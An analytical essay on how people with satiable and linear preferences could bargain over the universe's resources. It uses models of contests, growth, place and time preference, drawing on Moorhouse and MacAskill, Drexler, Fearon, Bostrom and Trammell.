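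A person is easily satisfied only if all her wants level off early. This condition is demanding, though perhaps less so than the formula suggests, because a want can be linear across the whole range of ordinary life and flatten soon after. If someone would pay twice as much for two copies of herself as for one, we learn very little about how she would value 10²⁰ copies. Better technology will also give people more ways to spend money on themselves, which may raise the level of wealth at which their desire for comfort is satisfied.

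### Linear wants that are not moral

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos's resources, most of those resources will go to the preferences for which the value of additional resources diminishes most slowly. They see no guarantee that those preferences will be altruistic. In their Forethought essay, they mention people who want copies of themselves or collections of galaxies, someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who wants more and more shrines to his own image while knowing that they benefit nobody else. Ideological aims can also be linear. A person might want as many people as possible to live by her own culture's customs, without asking whether that would be good for them.

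The argument from separability supports linear moral views, but it gives people no selfish reason to want a second billion galaxies. Whether many people would develop selfish linear preferences is therefore a question about the psychology of people with more wealth and longer lives than anyone has had so far.

Someone who wants to own as many galaxies as possible can offer easily satisfied people the same bargain as a total utilitarian could, because neither would lose much by leaving them the Milky Way. The bargain is more at risk if the common-sense majority also start to want galaxies for themselves.

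### Wants that depend on a rival

Some people want to have more than somebody else. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than her cosmic rival has. Economists call goods valued this way positional goods, and no amount of growth can satisfy everyone who wants the same one.

Suppose Ann and Ben are rivals, and each values the number of installations they own minus the number the other owns. If Ann has 10 and Ben has 6, Ann scores 4 and Ben scores −4. If both double their holdings, the scores become 8 and −8. The scores sum to zero however rich they become. If they care only about who has more, doubling makes no difference to them.

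A positional want can still take few resources to satisfy if other people don't care about it. People with no interest in art installations would happily let someone else own the most. Rivals can also compete on different scales, with one owning the most art and another having the oldest dynasty. But if several people want first place on the same scale, each has a reason to match whatever the others spend. The contest can then absorb as many resources as a linear want would, while leaving the contestants no better satisfied.

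Rivals of this kind could gain by agreeing to spend less on the contest. If two people with 1,000 units each agree to spend only 10 on installations, they remain level, as they would if each spent all 1,000, but each has 990 left for something else. Both would still want to be ahead, however.

### Evidence from people alive today

Economists often treat the value of income as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling adds about the same amount. A person who became a billion times richer would go through about 30 doublings, and the whole increase would be worth only about 30 times as much as the first doubling. On this view, each extra dollar adds much less value as people get richer, but the total value has no upper limit.

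It also tells us little about linear wants. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(*x*) plus a linear term so weak that she would spend nothing on it until she had $100 million. With less than that, she would behave exactly like someone with no linear want, so no survey of ordinary households, however large, could tell the two apart.

Billionaires are the closest we have to a test of how people would spend vastly greater wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% real return on that is $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Among people in rich countries, the proportion of income that goes to charity may even fall as wealth rises. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that vastly greater wealth would not much increase the share that people spend altruistically.

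The evidence is weak partly because of how Moorhouse and MacAskill estimated the $50 billion. They started from the roughly $190 billion that people worth more than $30 million gave in 2022, and assumed that billionaires made about a quarter of those gifts because they hold about a quarter of the group's wealth. This assumes that billionaires give away the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, so we can't use the estimate to learn whether they are more or less generous.

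A second problem is that billionaires save most of their income. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that gifts make up 20–50% of what billionaires spend. If so, billionaires spend $100–250 billion a year and save at least $550 billion. The 6% figure would greatly understate their altruism if they eventually gave the savings away, but it would be about right if they mainly wanted to own more, a desire that might never level off.

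The simple formula also fits poorly with how donors respond to effectiveness. If a charity turned out to be ten times as effective as people had thought, the weight on giving in √*x* + 0.025*y* would rise from 0.025 to 0.25, and the threshold would fall from $400 to $4. Someone with $400 would go from giving nothing to giving $396. But according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, donors who learn that charities are much more effective than they believed rarely give a much larger percentage of their income. The claim is offered without a study, and donors may simply doubt what they hear about effectiveness. Still, it fits the idea that people set aside a fixed share for good causes, in which case making shared goods cheaper would do less to increase funding for them.

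People who give each of their aims a fixed share of their budget would not end up spending almost everything on the aim whose returns diminish most slowly. Forethought suggests picturing such a person as two negotiators with one budget. One cares only about her private aims and the other only about shared goods, and they choose the split that maximises the product of their gains (Nash bargaining). If both have the same kind of diminishing returns, the split stays the same however rich she becomes. If the first values spending logarithmically and the second linearly, the share going to shared goods grows, but slowly. Using ln(1 + *x*) for the private side, private aims take about 12% of a $10,000 budget and still take 4% of $1 trillion. In the √*x* formula, they took 4% at $10,000 and almost nothing at $1 trillion.

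Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Between 8% and 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence, so some may have had positional wants in mind.

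Even if most people would be content with $10 million, satiable parties may be hard to find, because the survey question was about the respondent's own ideal life. Someone could answer "$1 million" and still want to use a galaxy for other people's benefit. Wants may also grow with income. CUSP reports that economists responded to the survey by citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who used American data from 1975 to 1991 to argue that new wants keep replacing satisfied ones. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reply that this conclusion came from highly selective parts of the dataset, which covers 11,865 people. None of these people were close to being able to own a star system, so the data don't show whether wants would keep growing at that level of wealth.

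### Do people value larger happy populations?

Among linear moral views, those that value additional happy lives have the most direct use for distant galaxies, so it matters how many people find them attractive. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (no change) to 7 (much better). On average, they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person 3.08.

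On the usual person-affecting view, the happy person should have scored 4. The economist Dean Spears also found that few people support the Asymmetry, the idea that a bad life is a reason not to create a child while a good life is no reason to create one. A commenter on the forum post *The psychology of population ethics* doubted that such ratings measure what researchers intend, because people asked about a new life also tend to think of the parents and society. The imaginary world in the experiment had no parents, but participants may still have thought of them.

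Someone can believe that adding one happy person is good without believing that adding a trillion is a trillion times as good. In another survey by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, people compared a population of 10 billion with one of "many more". When everyone had an excellent life, 46% thought the larger population was better, compared with 35% when the lives were merely good. Some respondents mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so they may not have been thinking only about the value of the lives.

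Caviola and colleagues found that people care about both total and average welfare. Participants preferred populations with more total welfare, but they also thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, which a total utilitarian would reject. People also respond poorly to scale. In an older study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people would pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. If that reflects what people value, and not just a failure to imagine large numbers, their concern levels off very early.

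Many people also give more weight to suffering than to happiness. Participants told to assume the happiness and suffering were equally intense still said, on average, that about 62% of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be a good thing. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, cites a 2017 survey of 14,866 people in which about a third ranked minimising suffering as the top aim for a future civilisation. Someone with that aim might need very few resources herself but would care a great deal about how others used theirs.

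### How common linear preferences might become

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make linear preferences more common, both by increasing wealth, for the reasons above, and by enabling more reflection. With cheap machine intelligence, a person could explore what she would think after millions of years of argument from many starting points, and she might find the case for linear values convincing. Caviola and colleagues found a small effect in this direction. Participants prompted to reflect showed a stronger preference for the population with more total welfare. However, a prompt in an online survey produces far less reflection than millions of years of argument would, and a preference for the larger total could still level off long before the scale of galaxies.

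People with linear preferences might also come to control more resources without anyone's preferences changing. Those who care about the far future may save more and have more children, although people can also be patient for selfish reasons. This process would also take time, which an early settlement might not allow. Forethought adds that people with sublinear preferences would be less willing to take risks for large rewards, and so would probably trade away most of their resources to people with linear ones. If so, people with sublinear preferences could remain a majority while owning very little of the universe.

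By contrast, Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on "the good" confusing, or would see a vastly more reflective version of themselves as an alien whose views they had no wish to adopt. They imagine someone who buys her partner a birthday present even though she may suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, she would spend the money differently. Others would ask AI advisers only how to pursue the religion or cause they already have, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

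Reflection could also scatter people's values. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to a random walk, in which people who start with similar values move further apart. On this picture, there is little reason to expect any particular view to prevail, but linear wants could still become common, because a person needs only one to keep wanting more resources. If reflection gave someone ten new wants, each with an independent 5% chance of being linear, she would have about a 40% chance of acquiring at least one linear want.

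Others may stay content as long as their friends and family do well. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill remark that its readers probably don't hold this view. That is likely true, and it is a reason to be cautious about forecasts from people who study the far future, who may find linear values more natural than most people do. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think most people's values probably can't be represented by numbers at all.

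Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when bargaining takes place, altruists will make up something like 10 in *N* of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of all people do, whatever *N* is. Linear preferences would then be about ten times as common as altruistic ones if 1 person in 100 is altruistic, and about a hundred times as common if 1 in 1,000 is.

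A tenth is a surprisingly low figure for the share of people with linear preferences if the argument about the slowest-diminishing want is right, because people who are millions of times richer should discover even their weakest linear preferences. The figure makes more sense if most people have no linear preferences, or if they make the trade before they are rich enough for those preferences to matter. The other nine-tenths would include people whose wants diminish slowly but never level off, and those people would ask for much more than the Milky Way.

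## How much both sides gain when one pool of resources is divided

What people gain from a bargain depends on what they want and what they would have had without it. A simple model separates these two factors. Its arithmetic is original, though its parts are familiar to economists.

Let the total resources be 1. The linear side, meaning the people who hold a linear view, gets a share *x*, which it values at *x*. The satiable side gets a share *y*, which it values at

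min(*y*/*k*, 1),

where *k* is the share that satisfies it. This value rises in a straight line until *y* reaches *k*, and then stays at 1. For a common-sense group that wants the Milky Way, *k* is about one billionth. Each side's figure is a fraction of the best outcome by its own standard.

The model also assumes that all resources are alike and that neither side minds what the other does with its share. Both assumptions are false in ways that matter for trade, but keeping them for now shows how much the two sides can gain from the division alone.

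### When each side's share is secure

Suppose a law or a stable balance of power guarantees each side its share even if they make no agreement. If the satiable side has less than *k*, both sides want more of the same resource, so any exchange that gives one side more leaves the other with less. If the satiable side held half of *k*, another half a billionth of the pool from the linear side would raise its utility from 0.5 to 1. This would be a gift, because the linear side would lose very little but get nothing in return.

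There is an exception if the satiable side's utopia is worthless until it is complete. A group with half of *k* then gets no value from its resources, but it could bet them with the linear side on a coin toss, double or nothing. The linear side would break even on average, and the satiable side would go from no chance of its utopia to a 50% chance.

If the satiable side has more than *k*, it has a surplus. Suppose each side holds half of everything and the satiable side needs only one billionth. It can't use the other 499,999,999 billionths it holds. Giving them to the linear side would raise that side's value from 0.5 to 0.999999999 and leave the satiable side no worse off, which is a Pareto improvement. But the satiable side would gain nothing, and the linear side has nothing to offer in return except more of the resources the satiable side already has too much of. If the satiable side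 held 99%, the transfer would multiply the linear side's value by about a hundred, and the satiable side would still have no reason to make it.

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral trade to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but acquires most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money. They suggest that a small utilitarian minority might similarly obtain most of the galaxies through "some sort of trade". The comparison works as long as the sellers still want money. An owner who already had all the money he could use would have no reason to sell his coin, and a satiable majority with secure holdings would likewise have no reason to trade away its galaxies.

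Real values probably don't stop rising exactly at *k*, and a smoother curve makes the satiable side slightly less willing to give. On the curve *y* / (*y* + *k*/99), a share of *k* provides 99% of the maximum value, and more resources always add a little. A side that owned half of everything and kept only *k* would lose 1% of its value. If it kept a hundred times *k*, which is a ten-millionth of everything, it would lose about 0.01%. These losses are small, but the linear side still has nothing to offer in return.

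Generosity could distribute the surplus in cases where trade can't. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that in a very rich world, tiny amounts of generosity would be enough to satisfy many values. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They calculate that the world economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings, before 5% of it could give everyone $40,000 a year. If a state became so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everybody in the world an excellent life, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% would matter much more than the difference between giving 0.1% and giving 10%.

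Bostrom and his colleagues also describe a planner who cares mostly about people who like to eat meat and slightly about animals. In a poor society, she might allow factory farming because it makes meat cheap. In a rich enough society, she would discourage it, even if she cared very little about animals. If she didn't care about them at all, no amount of growth would change her policy. They conclude that in a world of great abundance, it is more important to avoid having no altruism than to increase the average amount. This applies to values that have at least a little support and no direct opposition, and that lose out only because resources are scarce.

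In the model, a linear side that owned everything could raise the satiable side's value from 0 to 1 by giving up a billionth of its own. It would do so if it gave the satiable side's ideal more than a billionth of the weight it gave its own. A satiable side with a surplus would give it away if it cared about the other side's ideal at all. But its members might reasonably keep spare galaxies in case their wants grow, and that reason may outweigh a very slight concern for utilitarians.

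### When the winner takes everything

Now suppose that neither side's share is secure. The two sides will compete through war, politics or a race for technology, and the winner will take everything. If the satiable side wins with probability *p*, its expected value is *p* and the linear side's is 1 − *p*. If they instead agree that the satiable side gets *k* and the linear side gets the rest, their values are 1 and 1 − *k*. The satiable side gains 1 − *p* and the linear side gains *p* − *k*.

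When *p* is one half and *k* is one billionth, the deal raises the satiable side's expected value from 0.5 to 1 and the linear side's from 0.5 to 0.999999999. The satiable side had no reason to accept this same division when its share was secure.

The satiable side would even accept less than *k*. A share of *pk* is worth *p* to it, the same as the contest, so with these numbers it would settle for anything above half a billionth, or about half the stars in the Milky Way. The linear side would rather give up any share smaller than *p*, here one half, than fight. Both sides would therefore be better off settling than fighting if the satiable side got between half a billionth and a half. The satiable side has no use for more than *k*, so the two would bargain over the range from half a billionth to one billionth.

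The table shows how the gains change with the satiable side's chance of winning.

| Satiable side's chance of winning | Its value without a deal | Its value if it gets *k* | Linear side's value without a deal | Linear side's value if it gives up *k* | Least share the satiable side would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.999999999 | 0.99 billionths |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.999999999 | 0.5 billionths |
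| 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.999999999 | 0.01 billionths |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 | A millionth of a billionth |

The weaker side gains more from a deal, and a side that is almost sure to win gains very little. If the satiable side has a 1 in 10 billion chance of winning, it can't get all of *k*, because the linear side would rather fight than give up a full billionth of the resources. But the linear side would give up almost a ten-billionth, which would bring the satiable side's utility close to 0.1, nearly a billion times what it could expect from fighting.

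The figure *pk* depends on how the satiable side values shares below *k*. If the first planets matter most to it, and the value it gets rises with the square root of its share, it would accept a quarter of a billionth instead of a coin toss. If a partial utopia is worthless to it, it would insist on the whole billionth. Either way, it would demand a tiny fraction of what the linear side would concede.

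Political scientists use a similar model to explain why states usually prefer a settlement to a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two people who can divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for it, with equal chances of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any agreement that gives each of them more than $30. If fighting were free, they would gain nothing from an agreement if they cared only about the average amount of money, but they would still prefer some agreements to the fight if both disliked risk. The satiable side behaves like someone with an extreme dislike of risk, because it would rather have one billionth of the universe for certain than a coin toss for all of it.

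This makes the deal unusually robust to overconfidence. Suppose each person in Fearon's example is 75% sure of winning. Each then expects $55 from fighting, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Fearon replies that rational opponents know there is only one true probability, so some agreement must exist that both should prefer, even if private information keeps them from finding it. A satiable side and a linear side don't need to work out the true probability. If both are 75% sure of winning, the satiable side will accept as little as three-quarters of a billionth of the resources, and the linear side will give up as much as a quarter. Overconfidence rules out a deal only if the linear side puts its chance of losing below about one in a billion.

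Destruction also affects the two sides differently. If each side has an even chance of winning and the fight destroys a fifth of all resources, the linear side's expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The satiable side's stays at 0.5, because four-fifths of the universe would satisfy it as well as the whole. It would care about people killed in the fighting, but not about the lost resources as such.

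Fearon's argument also assumes that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the throne of Spain, which the candidates could not split. They could in principle have taken turns or drawn lots. According to Fearon, Mafia families have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A universe of billions of galaxies is much easier to divide than a throne. But if the sides are competing for the right to make laws that apply everywhere, they would first have to agree to limit that right to particular regions.

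Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) applies the same reasoning to humans and digital "super-beneficiaries", minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and the super-beneficiaries the rest. They estimate that this split is about 99.99% as good as the best option for a total utilitarian, and may be more than 90% as good as the best option from an ordinary human perspective. They therefore favour making the compromise more likely and both extremes less likely. By these figures, both sides would prefer the compromise to a winner-takes-all contest if humans had between a 0.01% and a 90% chance of winning.

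### When both sides are linear

If both sides have linear views, a share *x* of the resources is worth *x* to whichever side holds it. A contest that the first side wins with probability *p* is therefore worth *p* to it and 1 − *p* to its rival, the same as a peaceful division that gives them those shares.

We can see why on the kind of graph Ord uses, with one side's value on each axis. When both sides are linear, the possible divisions form a straight line from the outcome where the first side takes everything to the outcome where the second does. A gamble between these two outcomes is an average of them, so it lies on the same line. When one side is satiable, the gamble still lies on that line, but the possible divisions curve outwards, almost reaching the corner where both sides get everything they could want. The distance between the line and this corner is what the two sides can gain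 by agreeing.

The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that when two parties both value a resource linearly, and each has enough of it to compensate the other for any change, the frontier of possible deals is a straight line. This simplifies the calculations and makes several measures of the total gain agree, but the parties can't increase that total by moving the resource between them.

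Two linear sides can still gain by not fighting. If a contest with equal chances would destroy a fifth of all resources, each side expects 0.4 of the original total from it, while an even split gives each 0.5. Both would accept any split in which neither gets less than 0.4. The gain from an even split is large by ordinary standards. Tomasik is right that rivals can expect more from compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight, but for two linear sides the difference may be only the resources that the fight would destroy.

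Some people with linear views may also dislike gambling. Suppose one of them judges a gamble by the average of the square root of her share. A 50% chance of everything then scores 0.5, the same as a guaranteed quarter. If both sides judged gambles this way, each would accept as little as a quarter to avoid the contest, and an even split would give each twice that. Both would therefore gain by avoiding a fight, even one that destroyed nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little mutual gain between linear views, except possibly from hybrid goods, which serve both sides with the same resources.

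### When value keeps rising, but slowly

Sublinear views with no early ceiling fall between these cases. We can describe a logarithmic one by the formula

ln(1 + *Ry*) / ln(1 + *R*),

where *y* is the share of all resources and *R* sets the scale. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. If we take the upper figure for *R*, then *Ry* is the number of stars the side receives, and its value grows with the logarithm of that number.

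| Share of all resources | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| One star | 1.5% |
| A ten-billionth | 50% |
| A billionth (about the Milky Way's share) | 55% |
| 0.01% | 80% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 95% |
| Half | 98.5% |

In most of the table, multiplying resources by ten adds 5 percentage points. A person with this view gets half of everything she could hope for from a ten-billionth of the universe, but needs about 1% of the universe, or 10 million times the resources of the Milky Way, to reach 90%. The choice of *R* matters little, since reaching 90% takes about 1.6% of the universe if *R* is 10¹⁸ and about 0.6% if it is 10²².

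If she faces a linear opponent in an even contest, she should accept any share above a ten-billionth of the resources, and her opponent would give up any share below half. If they agree that she gets 1%, the deal is worth 0.9 to her and 0.99 to her opponent, while the contest is worth 0.5 to each. If she gets 10%, the values are 0.95 and 0.9. Both gain nearly as much as a satiable side and a linear side would.

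A logarithmic side is harder to deal with in two other ways. It never stops wanting more, so the two sides have opposed interests at every point between a ten-billionth and a half. It also demands much more when it is confident of winning. With a 90% chance of victory, it would insist on at least 1% of everything, and with a 99% chance, 63%. A satiable side with the same 99% chance would insist on less than a billionth. If the logarithmic side securely owned half of everything, it would have no surplus to give away, because keeping only 1% would lower its value from 98.5% to 90% of the maximum, and a linear side could not compensate it with more of the same resource.

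These numbers also cast doubt on Shulman and Bostrom's claim that humans might be 90% satisfied with 0.01% of all resources. On the logarithmic view, 0.01% gives only 80% when *R* is 10²⁰, and reaching 90% would take an *R* of about 10⁴⁰. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't spell out the argument for their figure, and presumes that it relies on diminishing returns. The critic adds that Bostrom had earlier questioned whether large increases in resources would do little for a person's wellbeing, since a world with digital minds might offer new, resource-intensive ways to live extremely well. Shulman and Bostrom say only that the compromise "may" be 90% as good, and this is much more plausible for someone whose satisfaction levels off than for someone whose satisfaction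 grows logarithmically with resources.

### Drexler's argument from growth

Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) gives another reason to expect agreement, which applies even when neither side is easier to satisfy than the other. When two actors divide a fixed quantity of resources, one's gain is the other's loss. If the total grows by 50%, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to take most of it. If the total grows a thousandfold, Drexler argues, each actor gains so much from a fair share that the difference between getting 50% and getting 90% seems relatively small.

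A thousandfold increase is far outside the experience of today's decision-makers. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the typical growth rate of the world economy, it would take about 200 years. He thinks AI could bring such an increase within the period people plan for.

Suppose two actors each start with half a unit of resources. If the total grows to 1.5 and one actor takes 90%, the other is left with 0.15, much less than before. If it grows to 1,000 and one actor takes 90%, the other gets 100, or 200 times what it started with. In a 2018 talk on the same idea, Drexler describes a future in which billionaires stay on top and build starships while the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft".

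Drexler assumes that utility is roughly the logarithm of resources. Getting 90% of the total instead of 50% then always adds the same amount of utility, ln(1.8) or about 0.59, however large the total is. As the total grows, this extra amount becomes smaller relative to the gain from an even split. After 50% growth, an even split adds about 0.41 to each actor's starting utility, and taking 90% instead would more than double the gain. After thousandfold growth, an even split adds 6.9, and taking 90% instead would raise the gain by less than a tenth.

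Growth therefore only slightly reduces the prize for grabbing, but it greatly increases what the grabber puts at risk. Suppose an actor can accept an even split or try to take 90%, keeping only its original half unit if the attempt fails. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile. The calculation uses Drexler's totals of 1.5 and 1,000 but is not his own.

| Total after growth | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
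|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 56% |
| 1 billion | 97% | 56% |

The argument works well for actors with logarithmic utility. After thousandfold growth, such an actor should try to take 90% only if it is more than 92% sure of success, and even more sure if failure could destroy what it already has. This agrees with Drexler's claim in the talk that trying to grab everything has a negative expected gain once we allow for risk. But an actor with linear utility should try whenever its chance of success is above 56%, and further growth hardly changes this threshold. The argument therefore assumes that both actors' returns diminish at least as fast as a logarithm's, and that there is a real danger that grabbing will fail.

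In a footnote, Drexler accepts that the logarithm doesn't quite describe how people value income. It implies that going from $100 million a year to $200 million is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, and he thinks most people would care far more about the smaller increase. If he is right, people's returns diminish faster than the formula suggests, and they have even less reason to try to take most of the resources. His argument also relies on people making a single decision about the whole increase. If a roughly thousandfold increase came as ten doublings, and the actors competed over each one separately, trying to take 90% would be worthwhile at each step if the chance of success were above 54%.

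Drexler recommends aiming for an outcome that every party finds reasonably fair. For two actors with logarithmic utility, an even split does this. When *R* is 10²⁰, each gets 98.5% of the most it could get, compared with 50% from an even contest. For a satiable side and a linear side, an even split would waste almost half the universe. The linear side would get only half of the most it could get, and might still prefer to fight if it thought its chances were better than even. If the satiable side kept only *k*, the linear side could gain almost nothing by fighting.

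### Who faces a risk, and when

Both sides have a strong reason to reach an agreement only while the result of a contest is uncertain. For instance, a linear side that had already won would lose a billionth of the pool by sharing and get nothing in return.

Bostrom and colleagues think this uncertainty exists now, because nobody is sure when advanced AI will arrive, where, or who will build it. Most people's returns from wealth diminish quickly, so most would benefit from an insurance-like arrangement that redistributes some of the gains afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is probably true of power. Most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's.

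People who securely hold resources today might also lose them during such a transition. Income could shift from workers to owners of capital if AI replaces human labour. The first group to build superintelligent AI might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Rapid technological change could ruin established firms and investors, and automated surveillance could let a government rule without wide support. Bostrom and his colleagues claim only that extreme shifts of wealth and power are more likely during such a transition than in ordinary times, not that any of these outcomes is likely.

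Suppose each side holds half of everything and an upheaval is about to give it all to one of them, with equal chances. The linear side holds half on average either way, so it loses nothing in expectation. The satiable side's expected utility falls from 1 to 0.5, and it would give up all but half a billionth of the resources to avoid this. If the linear side can prevent the upheaval, or can promise not to take everything if it wins, it has something valuable to trade.

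A society could also create a risky no-deal outcome on purpose. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) uses the example of the Roman consuls Julius Caesar and Bibulus, who disagreed bitterly in 59 BC. In its hypothetical version, if they can't agree on a policy, a lottery picks one with every option equally likely, so each consul compares any proposal with his average result from the lottery. If the options were giving everything to the satiable side, giving everything to the linear side, and giving the satiable side *k* and the linear side the rest, the lottery would be worth about two-thirds as much to each side as getting everything. Both would prefer to agree on the third option. But a satiable majority that already controlled everything would have no reason to accept a rule that put its position at risk.

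Even after a settlement, the satiable side might worry that a neighbour with almost a billion times its resources could attack it. Drexler suggests that defences can be strong enough to keep one actor's wealth from threatening another's security, though he says this needs further study. If the satiable side needed defences a tenth as large as the linear side's holdings, it would need about 9% of everything to feel safe, instead of a billionth. Agreement would still be much better for both sides than an even contest, since the satiable side would get 1 and the linear side 0.91. But the satiable side would then demand tens of millions of galaxies or more, almost all for defence.

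When the satiable side faces no risk, the linear side has to offer something the satiable side doesn't already have. It might own particular places the satiable side wants, or plan to do things the satiable side would give up resources to prevent. If it has nothing to offer, the utilitarians' share of the universe depends on whether the common-sense majority cares, even slightly, about what utilitarians value.

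## Trading resources that differ in place, time and risk

A satiable side with secure holdings may still want something the linear side owns, because resources differ. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill list several differences that would still matter to a society with mature technology. One group might want star systems with rocky, habitable planets, while another wants to preserve especially beautiful regions of space. Groups might also care to different degrees about where resources are, how soon they can use them, and how sure they are of getting them.

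### Place

Suppose each side owns half of every galaxy, and the common-sense side cares only about the Milky Way and values its share of it in proportion to size. Each side's holdings are then worth 0.5 to it. If the common-sense side swaps its half of every distant galaxy for the other half of the Milky Way, its value rises from 0.5 to 1, and the linear side's rises from 0.5 to 0.999999999. Two sides facing an even winner-takes-all contest could gain exactly as much by agreeing to this division instead, but here neither side faces any risk.

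The linear side would have agreed to much less. It gives up half a billionth of all resources, so it gains from any trade that gives it more than that, which is about a billionth of the common-sense side's resources in other galaxies.

The common-sense side gains only because it wants the whole Milky Way. If half the galaxy were enough for its utopia, it would already have everything it wanted. People attached to one place make better trading partners, because no other place can substitute for it. Someone who wants the Earth left to nature gets little from owning half of it if the other owners build cities on the rest, so she might trade any number of stars for the other half.

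Both sides can gain from trade even if neither is satiable. Suppose 10% of all resources are near Earth, and one side values each nearby unit nine times as much as a distant one, so that each region holds half of all possible value for that side. The other side values every unit equally, and each side owns half of both regions. The first side then gives up distant resources equal to 20% of the total and receives the other side's nearby holdings, which are 5% of the total. The first side goes from 0.5 to 0.64 of the maximum value on its own view, and the other side goes from 0.5 to 0.65 on its own. Both views are linear, since doubling all resources would double the value on each.

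### Time

Pure time preference is a preference for having good things sooner, apart from any other reason not to wait, such as the chance of dying first. Someone who discounts the future at 2% a year values a benefit 35 years away about half as much as the same benefit today, and one 100 years away about 14% as much.

Suppose two parties share a steady income that will last 1,000 years. One discounts at 2% a year and the other doesn't discount at all. If they split each year's income equally, each gets half of the value it would get from having all the income. If the impatient party instead takes all the income for the first 100 years and the patient party takes the rest, the impatient party gets about 86% of that value and the patient party gets 90%.

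| Patient party takes over after | Value to the impatient party | Value to the patient party |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 100 years | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 200 years | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 500 years | 0.99995 | 0.50 |

Both do better than with equal shares if the handover comes between about year 35 and year 500. The trade is better still if the income lasts longer. If it lasted a million years and the impatient party took the first 500, the impatient party would get 0.99995 of the value it places on the whole income, and the patient party would get 0.9995. The impatient party will own nothing after the handover and may regret the deal by then, but when it signs, it gives up almost nothing it cares about.

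The impatient party behaves like a satiable one, even without diminishing returns within any single year, because later years hardly count. The same reasoning applies to galaxies, since reaching them takes so long. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. Someone who discounted the future by one part in a million each year would value Andromeda at about 8% of what it would be worth to her today, and would see almost no value in a galaxy a billion light years away. With even a very weak time preference, a few nearby galaxies can therefore satisfy a view that is otherwise linear.

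A patient side whose values are linear in resources can also wait with little loss, since a delay of a few centuries would put almost none of the galaxies out of reach.

The example assumes that nobody can save. If the impatient party could earn 5% a year on its savings and valued every unit it spent equally apart from the 2% discount, it would always do better to save for another year than to spend. It would want to sell its later income only if its discount rate were higher than the rate of return.

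Philanthropists already face a version of this problem. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders who pay for the same shared good and differ only in patience. Even a slight difference can lead the impatient funder to pay for everything until a certain date and the patient funder to pay for everything afterwards.

As an example, suppose the funders have equal budgets and logarithmic utility, and discount at 2% and 1% a year. Under Trammell's formulas, if both commit to a spending plan at the same moment, the patient funder takes over after about 55 years. If they can watch each other and adjust, the impatient funder has an advantage. She spends faster because she knows that the patient funder will step in when her money runs out. The patient funder then takes over after about 40 years, and total spending drops suddenly by about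 39%.

The two funders divide the future this way without making a deal, but the patient funder does worse than under the first plan. Trammell proves that any feasible outcome both funders prefer to this one can also be an equilibrium, so an agreement could do better. The impatient funder's advantage depends on both funders wanting the same good. If she cared about something nobody else would pay for, she would have no reason to spend down her money and rely on a successor.

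People can trade over time only if they are allowed to save resources for later. Suppose a household with logarithmic utility discounts at 1% but must spend as if it discounted at 2%. By Trammell's formula for goods that people buy for themselves, this rule hurts the household as much as a 26% tax. A minimum spending rate can be far worse for a patient funder of a shared good. If impatient funders control almost all the money for his cause, he would give up nearly his whole budget to avoid the minimum, because his money does the most good after theirs has run out.

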